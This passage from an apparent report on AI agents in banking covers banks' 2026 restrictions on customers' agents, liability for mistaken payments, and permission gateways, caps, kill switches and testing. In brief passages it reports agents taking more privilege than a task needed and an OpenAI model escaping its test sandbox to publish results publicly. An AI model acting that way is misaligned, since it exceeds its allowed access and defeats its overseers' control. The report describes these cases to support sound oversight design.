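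Lost business is the hardest cost to estimate. If slow service drives away 20 customers a month who would each have brought in $500 over time, each month's departures cost the bank $10,000. The retail experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that availability matters. But people choose banks differently from retail goods, and Klarna brought back human staff partly out of concern for its brand. A bank that restricts its AI should record why customers leave before assuming they left for faster rivals.

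### Savings that the formulas leave out

An agent that acts alone needs people to test it, read its logs and answer questions from supervisors. At $40 an hour, 80 hours of such work a month costs $3,200, which cancels the staff-cost advantage of bounded autonomy over the quick review. Cancelling its advantage over internal assistance would take 1,280 hours a month, or about eight full-time employees. The bank also has to check its internal tool and its clerks' pasting, so bounded autonomy adds less compliance work than its total hours.

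Incidents cost money beyond the errors themselves. After a faulty update, staff have to find the affected customers, write to them, correct the accounts and explain the failure to the supervisor. Under internal assistance, clerks may notice after a few cases that a fee table is wrong. An agent working alone could apply the same table to thousands of cases, and *L* would then no longer be the average loss from separate mistakes.

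Internal assistance may also save a little on recruitment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year and that replacing one costs $10,000 to $20,000 in the United States. They also found that new workers with the tool were less likely to leave. At the hypothetical desk, with about 11 clerks, halving departures would save roughly $3,000 to $5,000 a month.

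Rare large losses could outweigh the savings from autonomy. When errors cost $30 each and the agent errs in 2% of cases, bounded autonomy is about $49,000 a month cheaper than internal assistance, or $587,000 a year. The risk of a $5 million loss would cancel that saving if autonomy made such a loss 12 percentage points more likely in any given year. For a $460 million loss, the size of Knight Capital's, an extra annual chance of about one in 800 would be enough. No bank can measure a probability that small from its own records. Clerks also cause rare large losses, as Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders showed.

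The bank has more control over the size of the loss than over its probability. If an agent can refund at most $50 per request and handles 10,000 requests a month, its refunds can't exceed $500,000 a month. This holds only if the limit applies to the total refunded for each request, even when the refund is split into several payments.

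## Deciding whether customers' own agents may use their accounts

The AI agents discussed so far work for the bank, but a customer can also use her own. She might ask Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, to pay her bills or find a better savings rate. Her bank then has to decide whether to let software into the account that it didn't choose and can't configure. A bank can stop its own agent from sending payments by removing the tool that sends them, but with a customer's agent it can control only what the account accepts.

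### How an agent gets in

The simplest way for a customer to let an agent use her account is to give it her username and password. The agent then clicks through the bank's website as she would, and can do everything she can do online, including adding a payee and sending money. If she wants it only to check her balance, she has to trust it to do nothing else, because the password doesn't limit what it can do.

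To the bank, an agent's visit looks like an ordinary one. Madison Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October 2026) that major US banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Many of the banks couldn't tell whether the customer had directed the agent's actions. Some had also tracked agents that phoned their call centres.

A data-sharing connection gives the bank more control. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) describes how Plaid, MX and Mastercard's Finicity link accounts to outside apps with the customer's approval. Typically, the customer logs in on the bank's page, and the bank issues a token, a digital key that gives access only to the data she chose. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, which govern one such service, cover what the bank will share, what the other company may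 use it for and how the customer can end the connection. The bank knows which company is requesting data and can cancel the token without changing her login.

In the United States, these connections mostly carry information. In Britain, licensed firms can also use them to start payments, and a bank may refuse such a firm only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. It would therefore be harder in Britain to impose an American-style block on an agent whose developer had a licence.

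Even read-only access adds load to the bank's systems. In a July 2025 memo that Advisor Perspectives quotes, a JPMorgan employee complained that intermediaries fetched data several times a day, "massively taxing our systems". By comparison, people open their banking apps about twice every three days.

### The restrictions of October 2026

JPMorgan Chase announced on its third-quarter results call that it would block outside agents from client accounts until it had built its own tools to protect customers (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). It cited the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. On 27 October, the bank changed its terms to forbid third parties from logging in with a customer's details (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*, a Swedish article).

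Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. The bank believes a person should approve money leaving an account. This is prior approval by the customer, the design Garfield AI uses for its legal letters. Albu adds that the bank is working with agent developers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

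Citigroup does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms, and says this protects accounts and information. Customers can still grant limited, read-only access through certain data-sharing providers.

Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents from its platforms, according to Mills's sources, although a spokesperson said the bank had not observed any "rogue AI agents" there. If both are right, the block is a precaution. Mills also reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, which they already allow for budgeting apps such as Quicken. So most banks are restricting agents' independent action more than their access to information.

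Wells Fargo appears in the same reports, but its best-documented change is to who bears the loss. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (Wells Fargo, 2026) announced new terms effective 24 November and described the part on outside AI tools as a clarification. Under these terms, the bank treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds the authority she gave it. She must also withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof of this and show it on request.

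A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that the bank can't always see when customers grant or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems. That is true when a customer shares a password, but it is a weaker excuse for a bank that could offer a connection that can be switched off.

Citi, PNC and Citizens issued similar terms or warnings in November. According to Colliander, Citi's customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it, and these terms don't apply to Citi's own agents.

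### Security or cheap deposits

Banks have reason to worry about agents that move money, because the leading models still often fail banking tests. But American lenders have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into better-paying products, and critics see a commercial motive in that concern.

Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

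Moving the money would earn a customer with $10,000 in an average checking account an extra $320 to $490 a year. She could do this without an agent, but most people don't bother, and banks have long relied on that.

Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are blocking outside agents while building their own. Apollo's economist partly supported the banks, arguing that they lend out these low-interest deposits, so losing them quickly could affect the whole financial system. That is a reason for regulators to watch deposit flows, but it is unrelated to whether an agent might pay the wrong person.

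Transfers between a customer's own accounts can help show whether a bank is blocking agents for security or to keep deposits. If the bank has checked that she owns both accounts, the risk of theft is low, but the bank still loses the deposit. Britain's nine largest current-account providers must already let licensed firms sweep money between a customer's own accounts within limits she sets. A US bank that solved the security problem and still refused such transfers would be protecting its deposits.

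Kacy Kim, who teaches marketing at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than every click, so a bank that insists on approving each payment makes an agent much less useful. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, which advises banks on compliance, asked American Banker what happens if a customer can prove she told her agent to stop but it carries on.

Developers can also point to section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual. Congress wrote that definition in 2010 with people and companies in mind, and the CFPB reopened its rule implementing section 1033 in 2025, partly to decide who counts as a representative. Even if the definition covers AI agents, section 1033 doesn't give anyone a right to send payments, because it applies only to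 information.

Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, told Wired that most consumers don't even know what agents are. The banks can therefore restrict agents today without affecting many people, and they have some time to build something better.

### Who pays for a $2,000 mistake

Suppose a customer tells her agent to pay $2,000 in rent, and it sends the money to the wrong person, who keeps it.

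In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, generally to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss. But a transfer by someone she gave access to her account doesn't count as unauthorised, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the authority she gave. So if she shared her password with the agent, she will probably lose the $2,000.

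"Probably" is necessary because, as Colliander notes, no regulator or court has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, then she made the payment herself, which wouldn't obviously help her.

The customer is better protected if a thief steals the password from the agent's developer. She never gave the thief access, so the $50 limit should apply, and federal law doesn't let a bank take that protection away by contract. Citi's term on hacked AI tools may therefore be unenforceable for consumer accounts in this case. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge that their terms apply only as far as the law allows.

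In Britain, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment, though in some cases it may deduct up to £35. A customer bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her login details, and a bank could argue that giving them to an agent counts as gross negligence. The bank can't rely on that argument if it didn't apply the authentication checks the law requires.

It is unclear whether the rent payment was unauthorised at all. The law firm Pinsent Masons' analysis *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* points out that someone who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month hasn't specifically authorised any single payment. Its proposal, which is not current law, is that regulators might first ask what the customer allowed the agent to do, then whether the payment fell within it. In this case the customer had given the agent authority but the rent payment fell outside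 it, and the company that deployed the agent might then have to take some responsibility.

The answer could change again if a scammer's fake invoice fooled the agent. The closest precedent is Britain's scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The sending bank usually reimburses the victim, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank covers half. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators might treat agents' payments similarly, which could expose banks to large losses because agents can pay quickly.

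The table shows the most likely outcome in each case if the customer reports the problem promptly. Courts have not settled any of the cases involving AI agents.

| What happened | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| She shared her password, and the agent paid the wrong person | She pays | Unclear; she pays if the payment counts as authorised or she was grossly negligent |
| She never gave the agent access, but it used a password saved on her computer | The bank pays, apart from up to $50 | The bank pays, apart from up to £35 |
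| She told the bank to cut the agent off, and it paid afterwards | The bank pays | The bank pays |
| A thief stole her password from the agent's developer | The bank pays, apart from up to $50 | The bank pays, apart from up to £35, unless she was grossly negligent |
| A fake invoice fooled the agent | She pays | The two banks split the loss, if the fraud scheme covers agents |

### What regulators are examining

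Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions on access, according to Albu, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. They seem less comfortable with terms that put losses on customers. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability terms are unfair. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining the same issue.

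These positions are compatible. A bank prevents losses by blocking agents, but if it lets them in and disclaims responsibility, it only moves the losses to people less able to prevent them.

Digital Transactions (2026) argues that rules on accountability need to change before losses grow, citing Zelle, the US payment network on which fraudsters tricked many customers into sending money. That precedent offers customers limited reassurance, because the CFPB sued three large banks over Zelle fraud in December 2024 but dropped the case three months later.

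In its payments priorities of 25 March 2026, the FCA said it would consider whether "change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments". Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) calls this the regulator's most concrete policy commitment on the technology so far. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a customer's explicit consent to a payment and were written with people in mind. The FCA has not changed any rules yet, but it is already working with the Treasury to modernise payment rules and could deal with agents in the same process.

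British officials also put less weight on human approval than Bank of America does. Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". Freshfields asks whether the Consumer Duty might require banks to accommodate customers who want agents to pay for things, but also notes that protecting customers could sometimes mean blocking agents.

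### Alternatives to a block

A bank can give a customer's agent narrower access than a password would. The most cautious option is read-only access, which still preserves some of the benefit. The agent can find a better savings account, for example, and the customer then makes one transfer herself. Read-only access does little, however, for someone who wants her bills paid while she is in hospital.

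A spending cap limits the loss without anyone having to assess each payment. Freshfields describes prepaid "AI wallets", from which an agent can spend without approval until the money runs out. If a customer puts $300 in the wallet, she can lose at most $300 from it, however the agent fails. Card networks have announced a similar design, in which the agent gets a single-purpose token instead of the card number and the customer sets limits on the token.

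A list of approved payees suits regular bills. It works only if the agent can't add to the list, so the bank has to require something the agent doesn't have, such as the customer's fingerprint, before adding a payee. A code sent by text message isn't enough if the agent can read the customer's messages.

A customer asked to confirm each payment may approve one she should have refused, as any human reviewer might, especially if she sees only a short description. The bank should at least show the payee's name, the amount and her original instruction together. A customer who chose an agent to save time may still press "confirm" without reading them.

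With verified digital identity, a customer could sign a digital mandate setting out what her agent may do, and the agent would present it to the bank. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, that banks are right to limit or block agents until such credentials exist. The credentials may take a while to arrive. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, though the European Commission doubts that all of them will meet the deadline, and the US federal government has left digital identity to the states.

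The same mandate would improve fraud checks. Many payments in quick succession usually suggest that a thief has taken over an account, but Freshfields notes that an agent can produce this pattern legitimately. A bank that knew the agent's identity and instructions could more easily tell its payments from a thief's.

| | What happens to the mistaken $2,000 payment | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
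| **Read-only access** | The agent can't send it | Payments by the agent |
| **A $300 spending cap** | The bank refuses it | Larger payments by the agent |
| **Approved payees** | The bank refuses it, unless the wrong person is on her list | Payments to anyone new until she adds them |
| **Confirmation by the customer** | She can stop it if she notices the wrong name | Time spent on every payment |
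| **Verified agent identity** | It may go through, but the bank can see which agent sent it and what she had allowed | The use of agents without credentials |

A bank can combine these approaches. It could let a verified agent move money freely between the customer's own accounts and pay her landlord and electricity company up to the usual amounts, and ask her to confirm anything else. The agent couldn't send $2,000 to a stranger without her approval, but it could still move her idle cash to an account that earns interest.

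## Enforcing a limit and deciding when to relax it

A bank can tell its agent never to refund more than $50, but this works only if the agent remembers the rule, reads it correctly and follows it every time. If the bank instead gives the agent a refund tool that rejects amounts over $50, an $80 refund will fail even if the agent attempts it.

### Why an instruction is a weak limit

Agents often use more power than a task needs if they have it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the company's coding agent, describes a staff member who wanted read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it.

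OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI had told one model to post its results only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment, then published the results on a public website.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) considers adding a security instruction to the prompt and training agents to treat powerful tools as a last resort. Under both remedies, the agent can still use the powerful tool. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for withholding it, because an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given, however capable it becomes. This holds only if the agent has no other route to the same power, and OpenAI's model had one. If the refund tool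 rejects refunds over $50 but the agent can also write directly to the bank's ledger, the limit is no stronger than an instruction in the prompt.

Some firms have a second AI model check each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares permission systems, doesn't treat such checks as deterministic. The checking model may not decide the same way each time, and an attacker's text can mislead it. It may still do better than a person clicking through prompts. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. Of these testers, 13.6% refused the command, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. Since the check missed 11%, a bank would still want fixed limits behind it.

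### Building the limit

In July 2026, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, published *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The bulletin details practices that firms "can consider", but doesn't make them compulsory. *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, notes that OSFI's existing requirements on technology, resilience and outside suppliers already apply to AI systems.

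The agent first needs its own identity. If it works through a clerk's login, it has all her permissions, the log records its refunds as hers, and the bank can't revoke its access without revoking hers. OSFI suggests a unique identity for each agent, with narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent. An agent answering a balance query then couldn't issue a refund, even if it issues refunds in other cases.

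Read-only access is enough for internal assistance, but the bank should also restrict what the agent reads. To settle a late fee, the agent needs the payment date and the fee policy, but not the customer's salary or any note about suspected money laundering.

If the agent may make any changes, the bank needs a list of allowed actions, and its systems should refuse everything else. A list of forbidden actions leaves gaps. For example, Anthropic's instructions before the false police tip ruled out purchases and logins but not forms. OSFI suggests enforcing the list through a gateway, which is software that checks each request before it reaches the bank's systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting the details of an action as well as the choice of tool. The gateway could, for example, allow a refund only to the account that paid the fee. The same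 paper warns that if an agent hands work to a second agent, the second shouldn't receive more authority than its part requires.

Caps on amount and frequency limit the damage when an allowed action repeatedly goes wrong. Suppose 3,000 of the desk's 10,000 monthly requests are fee disputes, or about 100 a day. A cap of 150 refunds a day would rarely delay a customer. If each refund is also limited to $50, a faulty fee table could cost the bank at most $7,500 a day.

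The bank can restrict direct contact by making the agent put its messages in a queue and giving only a separate system the credentials to send them. Staff can read each message before releasing it. The bank also has to look for less obvious channels for direct contact, such as a refund description that the agent writes and the customer sees in her banking app.

For high-risk actions, the payment or records system should require a clerk's approval, given with credentials the agent doesn't have. The approval should cover one exact amount and recipient, and lapse if the agent changes either.

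The log should record what the agent read, what it tried to do, what the gateway refused, who approved each action and how long each approval took. It should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Refused attempts need close review, because a burst of them may come from an agent looking for a way around a limit.

The final control is a way to stop the agent, which requires a plan for the work it leaves behind.

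### A sample permission table

This table shows how the hypothetical bank might begin, assuming it has verified the customer's identity and already tested refunds and card blocks.

| | What the agent can read | What it can change | Caps | Message to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balance query** | Balance and recent transactions | Nothing | One customer's records per case | The agent sends it |
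| **$30 fee refund** | The fee, the payment date and the fee policy | It refunds the fee to the account that paid it | $50 per fee; 150 refunds a day | The agent sends a fixed text once the ledger shows the refund |
| **Address change** | The current address and recent changes to contact details | Nothing until a clerk approves | One change per case | The queue holds it until a clerk approves; the bank also notifies the old address |
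| **Card block** | The card's status | It blocks the card but can't unblock it | One customer's cards per case; 50 blocks a day | The agent sends a fixed text |
| **Loan refusal** | Income documents and payment history | Nothing; it gives a loan officer the facts without a recommendation | One application per case | The loan officer writes it |

The agent can block a card but not unblock it, because unblocking a card by mistake may give a thief a working card, which is worse than the inconvenience of a mistaken block. When the agent reaches its daily cap on blocks, the remaining requests should go to a clerk immediately, because a customer with a stolen card can't wait until the next day.

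### How limits fail

Staff may start approving actions without reading them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment by the company, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A bank can measure the share of approvals that take under five seconds, and plant errors to see whether staff catch fewer of them after the first 50 approvals of a shift. Users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people may think harder about one large decision than about 50 small ones.

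When the AI only assists staff internally, the equivalent failure is that staff paste its text without reading it. If the share of replies that nearly copy the AI's draft and are sent within ten seconds rises from 5% to 20%, staff are increasingly, in effect, approving drafts before seeing them, with no record of that approval.

People also add permissions for convenience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permitted almost anything, and the share of users with them was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At a bank, an engineer might give the agent broader access to fix an urgent problem and never remove it. A firm can spot leftover access by counting the permissions that the agent hasn't used for 90 days and the temporary exceptions past their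 end date. OSFI suggests periodic recertification, in which someone has to confirm that the agent still needs each permission.

A limit that blocks too much legitimate work encourages such exceptions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks a limit prevents. The bank can count how often clerks do by hand what the gateway has just refused.

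The hardest failure to spot is when two permissions that are harmless separately become harmful together, such as changing an address and posting a replacement card. OSFI lists this kind of "tool chaining" among the risks of agents. A bank can count the accounts on which the agent did both within 30 days without a clerk checking. That count should be zero. OpenAI responded to a similar problem by adding a monitor that reviews the agent's whole run and can pause it. A bank can count only the combinations it has thought of, so it also needs people to look for new ones.

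### Stopping an agent without stopping payments

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that American examiners now ask banks about kill switches in routine examinations. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that such a switch needs a named owner, clear conditions for using it and someone who will explain the failure to the regulator.

Using the kill switch can itself cause an incident. Meghji, interviewed in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, points out that taking an agent offline while it is processing payments disrupts them if there is no fallback. Meghji recommends slowing the agent first, then narrowing what it may do, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it. At the bank desk, a manager could halve the refund cap, then remove card blocks from the agent's permitted actions, then send every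 refund to a clerk, and finally cancel the agent's credentials. A fault that is already doing serious harm would justify going straight to the last step.

Cancelling credentials is safer than just switching off the model. A-Team Insight notes that backup systems may restart a model elsewhere, and that actions it has already triggered can continue without it. A restarted copy without valid credentials can't access an account. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing access to payment systems could act as a kill switch for agents generally.

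Payments already under way need separate treatment. Each should carry a unique reference and a status, so a clerk can see whether it has left the bank. If someone sends the payment again, the payment system can use the reference to reject the duplicate.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them. An agent that was wrongly blocking 5,000 cards an hour would block about 49 more in that time. If staff took 45 minutes to decide, it would block 3,750 cards before they did, so a bank gains more from an earlier alarm than from a faster shutdown.

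OpenAI's system also stops model output if the system itself fails. A bank can't apply that rule everywhere. If an agent that screens card payments for theft stops working, the bank must either let payments through unscreened or delay every customer. The bank should choose a fallback beforehand, such as a simple rule that allows small payments and holds large ones.

The service desk needs people who can take over if the agent is stopped. Under bounded autonomy, staff worked 420 hours a month, or 14 hours a day. Without the agent, they would need 67 hours a day to handle about 333 requests. The clerks on duty can't cover that, but they could cover the urgent requests. If 15% are urgent, those 50 would take ten hours. The bank could deal with blocked cards and missing payments the same day and let fee disputes wait while it brings in trained staff from elsewhere. If the agent were stopped for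 a month, the bank would need about ten more full-time employees.

The plan works only if clerks still know how to do the work and can reach the systems they need. OSFI suggests testing for AI outages and setting up manual fallbacks. KPMG (2026) reports that over 90% of bank executives expect to cope with a major AI disruption, but more than a quarter have never tested for one. Computer Weekly reports that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has raised the possibility that, if an outage disables a whole bank, other banks could provide basic functions to its customers.

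### Relaxing a limit one action at a time

Before a bank lets its agent refund fees, it can test the agent on live cases without letting it issue refunds. The agent records what it would have done, and clerks handle the same cases without seeing its answers. When the agent and the clerk disagree, another person decides which was right, because the clerk may be wrong. Someone should also check a sample of the cases where they agree, in case both relied on the same outdated fee table.

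In the next stage, prior approval, the agent prepares real refunds and messages for a clerk to approve, which also tests the tools and the gateway. A separate team should recheck these cases, because errors the clerk misses would otherwise be counted as successes. If the results are good enough, the bank grants bounded autonomy for fee refunds only. Address changes and card blocks each need their own evidence, as in Utah's pilot, which counts each group of medicines separately.

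If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n* when that bound is small. At an error rate of *p*, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. A bank therefore needs about 3,000 error-free cases to support an error rate below 0.1%. With 300, it can only support a rate below 1%.

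Even a good agent may make a mistake during the test. If its true error rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the target, it has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a mistake. The bank can allow for an occasional mistake by using a larger sample.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,750 |
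| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |

The bank should choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it starts. If it restarts the count after every error without changing anything, even a poor agent will eventually produce a run without errors.

If the team that rechecks the cases finds only 80% of errors, the bank needs 3,750 cases in which the team finds no error, instead of 3,000. Checking them at eight minutes each takes 500 hours and costs $20,000.

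With 3,000 fee disputes a month, the desk can collect that many cases in about five weeks. If it receives only 300 address changes a month, collecting the same number will take more than a year, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. The bank can add closed cases to the sample or keep requiring prior approval for address changes.

Not every action needs an error rate as low as 0.1%. A wrong fee refund costs about $19 under the earlier assumptions, and bounded autonomy was the cheapest arrangement for refunds even with a 2% error rate. Ten errors in 1,000 cases would be good enough for refunds, because the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.7%. Resending payments needs a much lower rate because each error costs far more.

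### When the evidence no longer applies

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones and that errors occur independently. If all 3,000 cases came from a month in which fees didn't change, they are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week after a change, when one wrong entry could affect every refund. They are also weak evidence of how it will perform against fraudsters who adapt to it.

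A model update weakens the bank's evidence because it came from testing the old version. The new version may score better on average but fail on a type of request that the old one handled well. OSFI warns that changes to prompts, data sources, tools and outside services can also alter an agent's behaviour. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests reassessing a use of AI after a material change. The bank should ask its supplier for notice of updates and the option to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. It can rerun closed cases overnight, then again require approval before the agent acts on a new sample of live cases.

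A new kind of customer creates a similar gap. Suppose the bank starts serving small businesses, which account for only 20 of the 3,000 clean cases. The upper bound on the agent's error rate for businesses is about 14%. The agent can keep refunding personal customers' fees while clerks approve refunds for businesses.

Once the agent acts alone, the bank checks fewer cases and learns about errors more slowly. If clerks check 5% of 3,000 monthly refunds, they see 150. With a true error rate of 0.1%, that sample would contain two or more errors in only about 1% of months, so two errors would be a reasonable signal to restore prior approval. But if the error rate rose tenfold to 1%, the sample would contain two or more errors in only 44% of months. For the first few weeks, the bank should therefore check every refund after it is issued, and it should keep counting complaints and corrected entries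 after that.

These events should bring the limit back without waiting for a committee:

- two errors in the monthly sample of refunds
- a single severe error, such as revealing one customer's data to another
- a change to the model, its instructions or its tools that the bank hasn't tested
- a day on which the agent reaches its refund cap
- repeated attempts to do something the gateway refuses

Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. At a bank, any shift manager should be able to tighten a limit, but only the agent's named owner should be able to loosen it.

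Before loosening the limit, the owner needs to know what went wrong. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the incidents and turned them into new tests. When it replayed some of the situations with new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It then restored limited access and continued monitoring. A bank can likewise add each failed case to the closed cases it uses as tests. An agent that passes them still needs to be tested on a new sample of live cases, because the bank may have fixed only the errors it already knew about.
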